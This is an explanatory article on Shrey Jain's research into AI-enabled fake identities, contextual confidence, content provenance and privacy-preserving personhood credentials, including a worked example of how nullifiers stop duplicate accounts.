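# Shrey Jain on plural publics, contextual confidence and personhood credentials

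## Who Shrey Jain is and the problem he works on

On most websites one person can open as many accounts as they like, and nobody can tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or one. People have exploited this for decades. Some run sockpuppets, fake accounts posing as independent people, to make an opinion look popular or a rival business look bad. Others run networks of automated accounts and come back under new names each time a site bans them. When the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, bots filed nearly 18 million of them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *Personhood credentials* to show what can happen when a system sets no limit per person.

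Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many identities to manipulate a system that treats each identity as a separate participant. A shop assistant will eventually recognise a customer who keeps returning for free samples in different hats, but a website often has only an email address or phone number to identify someone, and anyone can get more of those.

Shrey Jain, an applied scientist at Microsoft, works on what generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request) does to this old problem. He has proposed two remedies with different co-authors. "Plural Publics", written in 2023 with Divya Siddarth and Glen Weyl, is about keeping messages within the setting their senders intended. "Contextual Confidence and Generative AI", written the same year with Hitzig and Mishkin, describes tools and policies to the same end. His 2024 paper with Adler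 and Hitzig proposes a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them.

Sockpuppets used to be expensive. Operators either paid people in low-wage countries to run them or relied on crude automation. Adler and colleagues argue that this reliance on human labour limited the scale and quality of online deception, and that AI removes that limit. AI-run accounts can now post opinions as if from personal experience, show faces of people who don't exist, appear on video calls and solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. Meanwhile, AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, and anyone can download open-weight models, which come with less moderation and monitoring than models a company runs on its own servers.

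Detecting AI-written text does not solve this problem, because an operator can have a thousand AI-run accounts repost things that real people wrote. The text is then human-written, but its popularity is fake. Much of Jain's work is therefore about who is behind an account, with relatively little on detecting machine-made content.

Jain has personal reasons for this work too. In 2023 he told Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* podcast that he no longer lived in the same city as his family and could reach them only through digital channels, at a time when scammers were targeting elderly people. He had also worked on election integrity at Microsoft, and worried about the same tricks being used on a much wider scale.

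### From a COVID-19 survey to Microsoft

Jain faced a small version of the fake-identity problem as a first-year engineering student at the University of Toronto. In March 2020, when his courses moved online, he and more than 25 collaborators took a little over a week to build Flatten, a website where people anonymously answered screening questions about COVID-19 symptoms. A live map showed potential and confirmed cases by the first part of the postal code. The team hoped for about 600,000 responses, a tenth of the population of Greater Toronto. One person could easily submit many anonymous responses. Jain told the University of Toronto that the team was tracking duplicate submissions and suspicious IP addresses. He admitted that self-reports could mislead, but said telephone hotlines asking the same questions had the same weakness.

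Flatten then adapted its survey for Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, where tests were scarce and many people had no smartphone. Over two months, 400 local volunteers, who received stipends, surveyed residents in person and gathered data from more than 115,000 people, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T startup leverages big data to fight COVID-19 in Mogadishu*. The regional administration used the results to set up 205 wash stations and provide emergency shelters in overcrowded areas. The team used volunteers because internet access was poor, not to prevent fraud, but meeting respondents in person also makes it much harder for an outsider to invent large numbers of them.

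Two years later, still under a University of Toronto affiliation, Jain was lead author of a paper on identity, *A Plural Decentralized Identity Frontier* (Jain, Erichsen and Weyl, 2022). He wrote it with Leon Erichsen of Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source software, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft. They compared two families of identity technology that blockchain developers were promoting as rivals, and favored neither. They argued that an early standard brings network effects, but everyone who has adopted it must then negotiate every later change. They thought identity systems were too immature to standardize, so developers should keep several designs going and let communities choose.

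Jain co-founded the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a research group at Microsoft Research previously called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory. Weyl describes himself as its leader in *Special Projects Division*. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Weyl, Jain and colleagues (2023) relaunched the group in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory* because of generative AI, which they expected to lower the cost of deception and raise its quality "dramatically". The group was based in Microsoft Research's Special Projects division, and its partners included Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, the Collective Intelligence Project and Protocol Labs. Its very broad programme included paying people for the data they create, more flexible educational records, tools for democratic deliberation, and training AI on spare computers outside the big data centres. Jain's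 own papers belong to the area the founders listed first, cryptographic ways to verify content and identity while protecting privacy.

The group still exists. As of November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page lists it as part of the company's Catalyst Lab. The page lists identity and provenance as one of the group's many concerns, along with data markets, civic technology and tools for religious communities.

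Microsoft's podcast introduced Jain as a technical project manager and applied scientist in 2023 and as a product manager in 2024. His Microsoft Research profile in February 2026 listed him as an applied scientist and still named him as co-founder of the Collaboratory. Much of his recent work has been in medicine. He was product lead of the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, which Microsoft unveiled at its Build conference in 2025 and which his profile now lists among previous projects. Microsoft's *Azure API for FHIR* blog credits another researcher, Yu (Aiden) Gu, with conceiving the orchestrator and leading the proof of concept.

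The Orchestrator, which is unrelated to online identity, coordinates AI agents that each specialize in an area such as radiology or patient history. It uses them to prepare for tumor boards, the meetings where cancer specialists decide on a patient's treatment. In *Demo* (2025), Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, including Jain, tested the patient-history agent alone on the records of 71 patients. They found that its summaries captured 94% of the most important facts, counting partial matches.

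### Plurality

The "plural" in the Collaboratory's name refers to plurality, a political idea about technology that Weyl shares with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Weyl and colleagues describe it as a future in which technology supports trust and collaboration across social differences without erasing them, and respects the context in which people communicate. Its advocates point to vTaiwan, a consultation process in which software searches citizens' comments for proposals that opposing camps accept. They also point to Community Notes on X, which attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree with each other rate the correction as helpful.

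A pluralist will distrust any single identity system for everyone, since people belong to many communities with different norms, and a body that controlled the only accepted proof of identity would hold power over all of them. This idea underlies Jain's 2022 paper and reappears in the 2024 proposal as a preference for many credential issuers over one. But plurality also depends on counting people accurately. If one faction can invent members, software that looks for agreement across camps will find whatever agreement that faction wants. So plural technologies need some defence against these Sybil attacks, preferably one that does not require everybody to register with the same authority.

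### Signatures, credentials and proofs

The defence that Jain and his co-authors propose rests on some standard tools of cryptography.

A digital signature, like a wax seal, shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer has two mathematically matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes a single character, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. When a university signs an electronic transcript, an employer can confirm the grades without calling the registrar. Signatures alone don't help against a Sybil attack, because one person can generate a thousand pairs of keys and sign as a thousand people.

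A digital credential is an electronic statement about a person that an issuer has checked and signed, and that the person can use repeatedly, such as a digital driving licence or diploma. It tends to reveal too much. Speaking on Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* in 2024, Zoë Hitzig, an economist then at OpenAI and a co-author of Jain's since 2023, gave the example of a customer at a bar. To prove that they are over 21, the customer hands over a licence that also shows where they live and whether they are an organ donor. The bartender probably does not care about the extra details, but a website might store all of it without the customer ever knowing.

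Jain and colleagues demonstrated a different weakness in 2022. In many systems a credential points to a lasting public identifier, a string of characters that stands for the holder. Critics of blockchain-based credentials had warned of "scarlet letters", damaging statements that a stranger attaches to someone's identifier without consent. Some thought a rival technology, verifiable credentials, was safe from this. Jain found a user of an identity app built on verifiable credentials, whose identifier was visible next to their Twitter handle, and without asking issued them a credential reading "Disco and Souls are siblings!!". Anyone could read the message and see whom it was about. Only the issuer could delete it, and others might have copied it by then. The text was harmless, but an accusation could have been attached in the same way. This was a single demonstration on one experimental system,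 but it was enough to disprove the claim that verifiable credentials were immune. It also shows why using the same identifier across sites puts a person at risk.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way out, because they can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ. The man puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can see the colours, so she always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is practically certain that the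 colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers can do the same with credentials. The customer's phone proves that it holds a licence with a valid state signature and a birth date more than 21 years ago, and the bar learns nothing else. Jain had already released an open-source credential for blockchains with Enrico Bottazzi that used zero-knowledge proofs, though he and his co-authors acknowledged in the 2022 paper that it was immature and would not scale well. The personhood credential applies the technique to the statement "I am a person".

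The issuer cannot use cryptography to determine whether an applicant is real or has applied before. A government can check a passport, and a company can scan an iris or a fingerprint. In a web of trust, people already accepted as real vouch for newcomers, so neither check is needed. This suits communities that distrust both governments and biometric scanners. But a dishonest member can vouch for people who do not exist, then use those fake identities to vouch for more.

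### How far the papers speak for Jain

Nearly everything Jain has published on identity is joint work, and his share in it varies. He is lead author of the three-author 2022 paper, and its central views can fairly be attributed to him. He is also first author of *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, which has three authors as well.

The 2024 paper on personhood credentials has 32 authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford, MIT, several identity companies and various civil-society groups. Jain is one of three corresponding authors, so he clearly had a large part in it, but Adler and colleagues warn in their acknowledgments against reading it as "the full point of view of any particular coauthor". They disagreed about whether issuers should rely on government documents, webs of trust or biometrics, and about whether a system should be open to people worldwide or serve a particular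 region. The paper leaves both questions open. One can attribute to Jain the view that personhood credentials are worth developing, since he has defended it in person, but one would need another source to say that he prefers passports to iris scans, or the reverse.

Jain's interviews are the best guide to his own views, and he is cautious in them. In 2023 he told Microsoft Research that the strategies in his own paper might backfire, because a verification stamp could make a message less credible to people who distrust its issuer. He also said that generative AI might improve communication and that he did not want to cast it as a villain. A year later, just after the personhood paper came out, Hitzig told Microsoft Research that such credentials let people be both anonymous and accountable. In the same conversation, Jain said that nobody yet knew how people would react to the credentials,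 or whether using them would make anyone more confident about whom they were dealing with.

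## Protecting the context of messages: "Plural Publics" and "Contextual Confidence and Generative AI"

Jain's two papers from 2023 both discuss a fraud that was then new. A scammer uses AI to clone a woman's voice from a video she posted online, then phones her father. The scammer uses the cloned voice to tell him that she is in trouble and needs money immediately. *Plural Publics* (Jain, Siddarth and Weyl, 2023) treats such calls as an extreme case of the common online problem of words and images leaving the setting they were made for.

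### Groups that share a background

Speakers leave most things unsaid and rely on listeners to fill them in from a shared language, history or profession. Jain and his co-authors call this background context, and they think it has to be approximately common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) show why the extra layers matter. People from around the world may all know English, but until they realize that the others know it too, they will be stuck speaking separate languages. Common knowledge can usually only be approximate because people are rarely certain about what others know. Game theorists often use a weaker condition, in which everyone thinks the fact has at least probability p, everyone thinks there is at least probability p that everyone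 thinks so, and so on.

The internet makes context harder to rely on. People talk to many strangers and can't tell what those strangers already know. Messages also easily reach audiences they were not meant for, so an employer may see a joke between friends and take it literally. Media scholars such as danah boyd call this context collapse. Jain and colleagues worry that people who expect context collapse will stop speaking freely. Generative AI worsens the problem by taking in material from everywhere and recombining it for any purpose. *Plural Publics*, a blog post by Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl (2023) that shares the paper's title, added that people may soon get most of their information from global AI models, and that this information won't be meant for any known audience.

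Privacy is the usual answer to unwanted exposure, but most privacy researchers and lawmakers sort facts into private and public. That leaves out groups, such as a family or a patients' forum, that share things among themselves but not with outsiders. "Plural Publics" calls a digital channel a "public" when its members are confident of the context they share, and it advocates many such publics. The paper takes the word from the philosopher John Dewey, who used it for groups that form to act together on a shared concern. It draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel for the idea that shared secrets make such action possible.

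Finally, they argue that authoritarian rulers can tolerate citizens who keep to themselves but fear citizens who coordinate out of the state's sight. They draw support from Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote that a despot will forgive his subjects for not loving him so long as they do not love each other. They also cite Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, which fits less well, because Arendt thought that ordinary tyrannies leave private life alone but that totalitarian governments destroy it along with public life. Individual privacy therefore probably matters more to democracy than Jain and his co-authors allow. Still, they are right that protecting each person's data does little for a group whose members need to talk among themselves.

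They suggest five tools for building publics and find fault with most of them:

- Group chats give members a shared setting, but anyone can take a screenshot, and nobody knows how many members are paying attention.
- Deniable and disappearing messages stop a recipient from proving to outsiders what someone said.
- Distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies, give every computer in a network the same record. The people who run those computers may not have read it, and most ledgers are too slow, expensive and exposed.
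- Identity certificates let members prove that they belong, but thieves can steal the keys.
- End-to-end encryption keeps outsiders from reading a conversation, but the group still has to establish who is supposed to be in it.

Jain and his co-authors don't consider any of these tools necessary or sufficient. They also admit that criminal organizations need protected channels. A channel that keeps out a despot's police also keeps out every other police force, and the paper has no solution for this.

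### Contextual confidence

In October 2023 Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin turned this argument into a framework for people who build or regulate AI. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* defines context as the who, why, where, when and how of an exchange, as distinct from what it is about. People have contextual confidence when they can identify the authentic context of an exchange and protect what they say from reuse outside it. Neither condition holds in the cloned call. The daughter could not protect her recording from reuse, so her father cannot identify who is calling.

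Context may not be something anyone can identify once and for all. *Context Collapse* (2026), a paper about generative AI in workplaces, draws on linguists and social scientists who think that the people in a conversation continually construct its context. If they are right, a signature or certificate can establish only part of that context. This limit matters little for the father, because who is calling him is a plain fact, but it matters more for the "why" and the "how". Jain and his co-authors concede that the concept is "somewhat slippery" and that they offer little guidance on which parts of context to prioritize.

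Their framework extends Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. (Adler and colleagues later took the same view of privacy in their paper on personhood credentials.) Nissenbaum's theory is used to judge particular flows of information, while contextual confidence describes a whole system of communication in which violations of her norms are unlikely. It also covers authenticity, which Jain and his co-authors consider inseparable from privacy. People can't set norms for an exchange without knowing who is in it, and that knowledge may not help if anyone can then share what they say outside the exchange.

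They contrast this with "information integrity", which measures information against a standard of accuracy. An honest breaking news story can turn out to be wrong the next day. In their view, communication needs truthfulness, a commitment to say only what one believes. Fact-checking would do little to help the father, since the caller's story may be plausible and the lie is about who is calling.

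"Contextual Confidence and Generative AI" tries to show what its framework adds with the example of a chief executive who trains an AI model to attend meetings for her. A privacy review might remove so much sensitive data that the model becomes useless, and an accuracy review might have her checking its answers all day. The framework recommends that employees pass a comprehension test before using the model, that the company be able to prove which model is running, that outgoing messages disclose the model's use, and that off-the-record conversations use deniable messages. This advice is sensible, but the example doesn't show that contextual confidence improves on Nissenbaum's theory. The privacy review treats privacy as secrecy and control over data, a view Nissenbaum opposes, and her theory might well have led to the same advice.

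"Contextual Confidence and Generative AI" lists eleven ways in which generative AI threatens context. Five make context harder to identify, because AI can impersonate a particular person, imitate members of a cultural group, stand in for someone with their consent, pass for another AI model (such as one that doctors have approved), or fake popular support. The other six make context harder to protect. AI can spread targeted content in bulk, obscure where content came from, misrepresent groups, leak or infer personal details, and fill the web with output that degrades later models. The sixth threat is a specialist model without restrictions on access, such as a diagnostic tool that patients misread. The two categories overlap, and the paper uses one case under both. Indigenous activists objected to OpenAI's speech-recognition tool Whisper, which was trained on thousands of hours of Māori,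 because they feared it would distort and appropriate their culture.

Neither paper tests its proposals, and Jain told Microsoft Research in 2023 that he and his co-authors had done no empirical research on how their strategies would work for different people. Contextual confidence has had some influence, though the clearest example comes from Jain's own collaborators. Weyl and Siddarth, his co-authors on "Plural Publics", helped write *Prosocial Media*, which makes contextual confidence a design goal for social networks. *Prosocial Media* proposes, but does not test, labelling posts with the communities that broadly accept them or disagree about them, so that readers don't mistake a narrow group's view for a consensus.

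### What would help the father

The easiest defence to adopt is what Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin call a relational password, a secret that comes out of a relationship. The father could ask the caller to name her third-grade teacher. This works on any phone and needs no company's cooperation. "Plural Publics" has the motto "Our secrets will be our Turing Tests", and a relational password is the simplest version of that idea. It has weaknesses, some of which Jain and colleagues point out. A password that the family agrees on and writes down is easy to use but easy to steal. A shared memory is harder to steal, but a frightened person may not recall it. The father also has to be suspicious enough to ask, and a teacher's name may be online. Colleagues who barely know each other would have trouble finding a good secret.

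Content provenance is less useful here. Under the leading standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or program attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, called a manifest. An ordinary phone call has no manifest. If the scammer sent a voice message instead, the missing manifest would prove little, because most genuine family recordings don't have one either. Provenance works better for news photographs, which publishers have a reason to sign and readers to check. Even then, a valid manifest identifies the signer and shows that the file hasn't changed since signing, but doesn't show that the content is true.

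A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output so that software can recognize it later. It could expose the cloned voice if the scammer's tool added one and software on the father's end checked for it. A scammer will prefer a tool that doesn't add one. Jain and his co-authors warned in 2023 that strict rules for the big models might push bad actors towards unregulated ones.

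Later work gives more reason for caution. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, concludes that no foolproof method exists. It cites research in which attackers removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Manifests are even easier to lose. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that users can strip them and that platforms may drop them when re-encoding an upload. The Microsoft study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that checking tools label it as AI-modified and people dismiss it as fake.

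Young and colleagues recommend combining a signed manifest with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy, so that software can recover the manifest if someone strips it. They think this can give high confidence under defined conditions, but not for recordings from conventional offline cameras, whose hardware is too easy to tamper with. They also expect government hackers to be able to defeat every method they studied. Some lawmakers have asked for more than engineers can deliver. As it stood in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act called for markings that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible.

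Provenance can also bring privacy and authenticity into conflict, which the 2023 paper plays down by treating them as two aspects of the same thing. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes hiding user-identifying information in AI-generated content so that investigators can trace misuse, which helps to identify context but reduces the creator's protection. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on letting people sign content without revealing who they are, because a signature could expose them to retaliation. Meeting both goals takes additional cryptography.

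XPOC (Cross-Platform Origin of Content), a simpler tool that Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin cite as an early example of decentralized provenance, does not involve signing files. Paquin (2023) built it with colleagues at Microsoft and announced it in a blog post that September. For example, a politician puts a file on her website that lists her real social media accounts and the videos she has approved, and each account carries a tag pointing back to the website. A browser extension follows the tag and checks whether the account is on the list. An impostor can copy the tag but can't add a fake account to the politician's list. The platforms don't need to cooperate. Microsoft's *Cross-Platform Origin of Content (XPOC) framework* explains that the tool does not protect the content itself and that nothing stops people from listing videos they had no part in. Paquin said that it "won't magically solve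 the issue". It seems to have made little progress since. Microsoft's specification is still at version 0.3, the version used in its example from October 2023, and Microsoft Research's overview of its provenance projects omits XPOC.

### Messages that only one person can verify

An ordinary digital signature convinces anyone who sees it, so a recipient can forward a private message along with proof of who wrote it. A designated verifier signature convinces only the recipient. In effect, it proves that whoever made it holds either the sender's private key or the recipient's. If the daughter sends her father a message signed this way, he knows he didn't make the signature, so she must have. An outsider can't rule out that the father made it, so he can't prove to anyone else that she wrote the message.

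If the family's phones used such signatures routinely, the father could ignore an urgent message that lacked a valid one. The signatures would not help with an ordinary call from an unknown number. They also would not have prevented the cloning, because software can copy a voice from a recording even if nobody can prove the recording is real. Deniability also fails when the outsider trusts the recipient, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They expect people to rely more on verification as convincing fakes spread, which would make deniability more effective because a leaked message without proof would persuade fewer people. This is a prediction about behavior, though, and people have long believed leaked screenshots without cryptographic proof.

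Jain and his co-authors sort their strategies into containment, which reacts to problems the internet already had, and mobilization, which sets norms early for problems that are not yet widespread. Provenance counts as containment, and watermarks and relational passwords count as mobilization. But the paper's summary table lists deniable messages as mobilization and data verification (proving what data a model learned from) as containment, while the text classifies them the other way around. This may just be an editing mistake, but the boundary is unclear elsewhere too. Relational passwords count as mobilization, yet scammers were already cloning voices months before the paper came out. Deniable messages address both an old problem, forwarding, and a new one, the reuse of AI output. A strategy's category depends on the date and the problem considered, so the distinction is not very reliable.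 The division between identifying and protecting context is more useful because it sorts tools by their purpose.

### Who should vouch for people

Several of these tools need someone to confirm who holds a key, and governments and large companies are the obvious candidates. Jain and colleagues see the appeal of a central issuer, which could let the daughter tag her calls and messages as hers, but they worry that it may use what it learns outside the setting in which people shared it. India presented its national identity system, Aadhaar, as optional but also required it for filing taxes, and critics fear surveillance because it tracks people across many parts of their lives. Jain and colleagues also worry about Worldcoin, a private project that aims to issue digital identities worldwide, because a small group holds much of the decision-making power and because its operations across borders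 could undermine data protection rules.

They are more interested in identity that rests on many social ties. An employer, a university and some friends might each attest to one part of a person's life, so that no single body knows all of it. This extends the web of trust and fits the pluralist distrust of a single authority. But the paper's examples of central and social identity overlap. Signing in to other websites with a Google account appears under both headings, as does Worldcoin's credential, World ID. People can choose among login providers such as Google, but each provider is still a powerful company.

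Social identity is open to the same false vouching as any web of trust, and AI accounts could also talk real people into vouching for them. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin suggest giving less weight to attestations that come from the same circle, so that ten from one office count for less than ten from unrelated places. They point out that publishing the formula would let skilled attackers work around it, while keeping it secret would require everyone to trust the designers.

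Sandi, a reputation system for messages that Jain helped design, shows how much depends on solving this problem. Durak, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Sandi*, with Jain among the six authors, describe a server that keeps a score for each registered sender. The sender attaches a tag showing a rough version of the score, and a recipient who finds the message inappropriate can use the tag to report it. At the end of each period, which might be a day or a week, the server updates the score s from the number of reports x:

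- If x is at least k, the number of reports the system tolerates, the new score is s − x + k.
- If x is below k and s is not negative, the score rises by a small amount b, up to a maximum M.
- If x is below k and s is negative, the new score is s − x + k, but no higher than zero.

Suppose k is 3, b is 0.5 and M is 10. A sender with a score of 8 who receives seven reports drops to 4 and needs eight quiet periods to get back to 8. Durak and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sender with a good strategy picks the messages that offer the most reward for the risk of a report, and stops sending for the period after at most k reports. *Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the paper, does not list Jain as an author. It ties each tag to its original recipient and makes the tag invalid when someone forwards it, partly to avoid context collapse.

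The team built a prototype that takes about a third of a millisecond of computing to create a tag, but in 2023 they had not yet studied whether it helps real users. Sandi works only between two parties, because the author of a public post would risk too much if everyone who saw it could report it, and almost nothing if only one report counted. The server also can't tell malicious reports from honest ones. Most importantly, a scammer with a ruined score could open a new account. Durak and colleagues leave this problem to others and assume that the registration process stops one person from creating many accounts.

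## The case for personhood credentials

The designers of Sandi left it to others to stop one person from opening many accounts. Jain was already working on that problem in 2023, with democratic politics in mind. In 2020, the researchers Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators, posing as constituents. Students wrote half of the emails and AI wrote the other half. The AI-written emails drew only 2 percent fewer replies than the students' emails.

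In *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*, Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) expected such impersonation to spread and worried about how governments would respond. A government that can't tell citizens from bots may make everyone use a central identity system, which a later government could abuse. The Taliban took over biometric databases that foreign governments had built in Afghanistan, one with records of at least 2.5 million people, and there is evidence that they used the data to target opponents. Estonia's digital identity system lets citizens see who has looked at their information, but the government controls the log and could alter it.

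Jain and three co-authors shared the pluralist preference for many sources of identity over one. They asked policymakers to support standards bodies for digital identity, give developers of decentralized tools legal clarity, and fund research into which systems work. The request for legal clarity fits the co-authors' affiliation, since all three were from the Decentralization Research Center. They also noted that proving someone is human may not be enough. If 20 million people in mainland China proved they were human, they could still swamp Taiwan's online debates, so Taiwan would need proof that participants were its citizens.

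The 2024 paper on personhood credentials, last revised in January 2025, is more open to a role for governments. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. This is compatible with the earlier warning because their design prevents the state from seeing where people use the credential.

### What AI cannot fake

Adler and colleagues think AI can't pass as a person offline or forge sound cryptography, however well it writes or imitates a face on video. Their proposal relies on both limits. An issuer can include an offline step when it gives out credentials and rely on cryptography from then on. The offline step may have happened years ago. For example, the issuer can accept a passport, because its holder had to go through in-person checks to get it.

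The claim about cryptography depends on particular mathematical problems that neither people nor machines can currently solve efficiently. If AI found a way to solve one, issuers would have to switch to a scheme based on another. Someone running a network of AI accounts could also pay people to enrol in person, but each person could get only one credential from each issuer.

A credential shows only that an issuer accepted someone as a real person who had not enrolled before, not that the same person is using it now.

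Adler and colleagues argue that existing defences are inadequate, each for its own reasons:

- CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, need tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and these are running out. Bots could already pay human workers a fraction of a cent to solve each one.
- Fees exclude poorer users but not fraudsters who earn more than the fee. Virtual cards get around credit card checks.
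- AI-content detectors miss reposted human writing and can flag honest people, such as a man who has lost his speech and uses AI to talk on the phone in his own voice.
- ID selfies, in which a user holds up a driving licence to the camera, reveal far more than a website needs. AI can fake them, and fraudsters can buy photos of real people holding their passports.
- Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk.

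These defences still have some value. Many websites that use CAPTCHAs only want to make abuse unprofitable and don't mind if a few bots get through. But making abuse unprofitable also becomes harder as AI gets cheaper.

### How a credential works

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for personhood credentials. The first is a credential limit, under which an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. To limit the use of stolen and sold credentials, the credential must also expire or the issuer must periodically recheck its holder. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means a holder has a separate pseudonym at each service and nobody can connect these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

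Cryptographers have been designing credentials with similar properties since the 1980s, and Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build them. Suppose Maya wants a credential from her state's licensing office. Her phone generates a private key and a matching public key. The office checks her driving licence and confirms that nobody has enrolled with it before. It then lets her add one public key to its list of valid keys, while the private key stays on her phone. The office has to record that someone has enrolled with this licence, but it doesn't have to record which key is Maya's.

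When Maya joins an online forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The forum learns that she has a valid credential, but not which one. By itself, this proof wouldn't stop her from opening a thousand accounts, because the forum couldn't tell that the same person was behind them. So her phone also sends a nullifier, a code computed from her credential and the forum's name. In a simple version,

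nullifier = H(private key, service name)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string that nobody can feasibly turn back. The same key and service name always give the same code, while another service name gives an unrelated one. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that Maya's phone computed the code correctly, or she could invent a new one each time. The private key is essential here. If the code depended only on her public key, the forum could run every key on the list through H and see which one produced her code. Designers of digital cash used similar codes to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

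Suppose Maya joins the forum, tries to join again under another name, and then opens an account at an online shop. The table shows what each party sees, with codes much shorter than real ones.

| Step | Issuer | Forum | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya enrols | Her licence and a new public key | Nothing | Nothing |
| She joins the forum | Nothing | A valid proof and a new code, 7F3A, so it opens an account | Nothing |
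| She tries to join the forum again | Nothing | A valid proof and 7F3A again, so it refuses | Nothing |
| She joins the shop | Nothing | Nothing | A valid proof and a new code, C91E, so it opens an account |

If all three pooled their records, they would have Maya's licence number, a list of public keys and two codes. Nothing in the credential system would connect 7F3A to C91E, or either code to Maya. Other information might still connect them, since the shop may need her address and both sites may recognize her browser. Adler and colleagues promise only that the credential won't make these connections.

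The forum could also allow more than one account. In a conversation with Microsoft Research, Hitzig gave the example of a social media platform that allows five per person. Adler and colleagues note that a site could allow several accounts without being able to tell that they belong to the same person. One way is to add a number from 1 to 5 to the inputs of H, which gives each person five unrelated codes. But a user banned from one account can keep using the other four.

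### Checking that nobody enrols twice

The cryptography is useless if Maya can enrol ten times. Adler and colleagues describe three methods an issuer can use, separately or together, to prevent this.

Existing documents are the easiest to start with, because governments already limit how many most people can get. A passport is a much better basis than a library card, because it is harder to get several. Many passports also contain a chip with signed data, so an issuer can check them electronically. Identity cards in the United States often lack such a chip, so an issuer must either see the card in person or trust a photo or video that AI can fake. Around 850 million people have no official identity document.

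Biometrics would include most of these people, since nearly everyone has a fingerprint or an iris to scan. The issuer compares each new scan with those it already holds. But accuracy can vary between demographic groups, and outsiders can't easily confirm that a scanner has no hidden back door. Jain and colleagues also warned in 2023 that people can't change their iris after a leak the way they could change a password.

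The best-known biometric system is World ID, and two of the 2024 paper's three corresponding authors had a connection to it. Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's initial development. Adler and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, thank a member of Tools for Humanity for contributing to their ideas, and state that they endorse no particular system. This is a conflict of interest, because Altman runs a company whose products make people harder to tell from AI and co-founded another that offers a remedy. But the proposal doesn't require biometrics, and a government office could issue the credentials. Jain had also criticized Worldcoin the year before, when he and his co-authors noted that it had set aside 25 percent of its tokens for its team and investors. They also noted that it had reprimanded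 some operators for trying to fake scans, the kind of fraud an issuer has to prevent.

A web of trust usually starts with a few people whom the issuer has verified in some other way, perhaps at a "pseudonym party", where everyone turns up in person at the same time so that nobody can enrol in two places. These people then vouch for others. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but poor evidence that they haven't enrolled before, because a person's colleagues and tennis club may each vouch for them under a different name. In 2023 Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin suggested giving extra weight to vouching from unrelated circles, but these are also the circles least likely to notice a duplicate. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a photo that only a few trusted contacts can see but that software can compare with other members' photos. This comparison is a form of biometrics, which some people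 may have joined a web of trust to avoid.

Documents seem the most practical choice where people trust their government and have passports with chips. A refugee without papers has to choose between a biometric scan and having friends vouch for them.

### Why have several issuers

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. With only one issuer, anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. The limit matters because credentials would do little against mass deception if people could get as many as they liked.

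A person can therefore collect a credential from every issuer. If a service accepts m issuers and allows k accounts per credential, someone who wants N fake accounts needs the credentials of at least N/(mk) people, rounded up. With three issuers and one account per credential, 10,000 fake accounts require at least 3,334 people. Allowing five accounts per credential lowers that to 667, and accepting 100 issuers with one account per credential lowers it to 100. All of these improve on a website where one person can open all 10,000 accounts, but the drop from 3,334 people to 100 shows why a service has to be selective about issuers. These figures also assume that every issuer keeps to its limit, since a single corrupt issuer could supply all 10,000 credentials.

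A service can reduce duplicates by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether someone has already used it. But some people may have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another.

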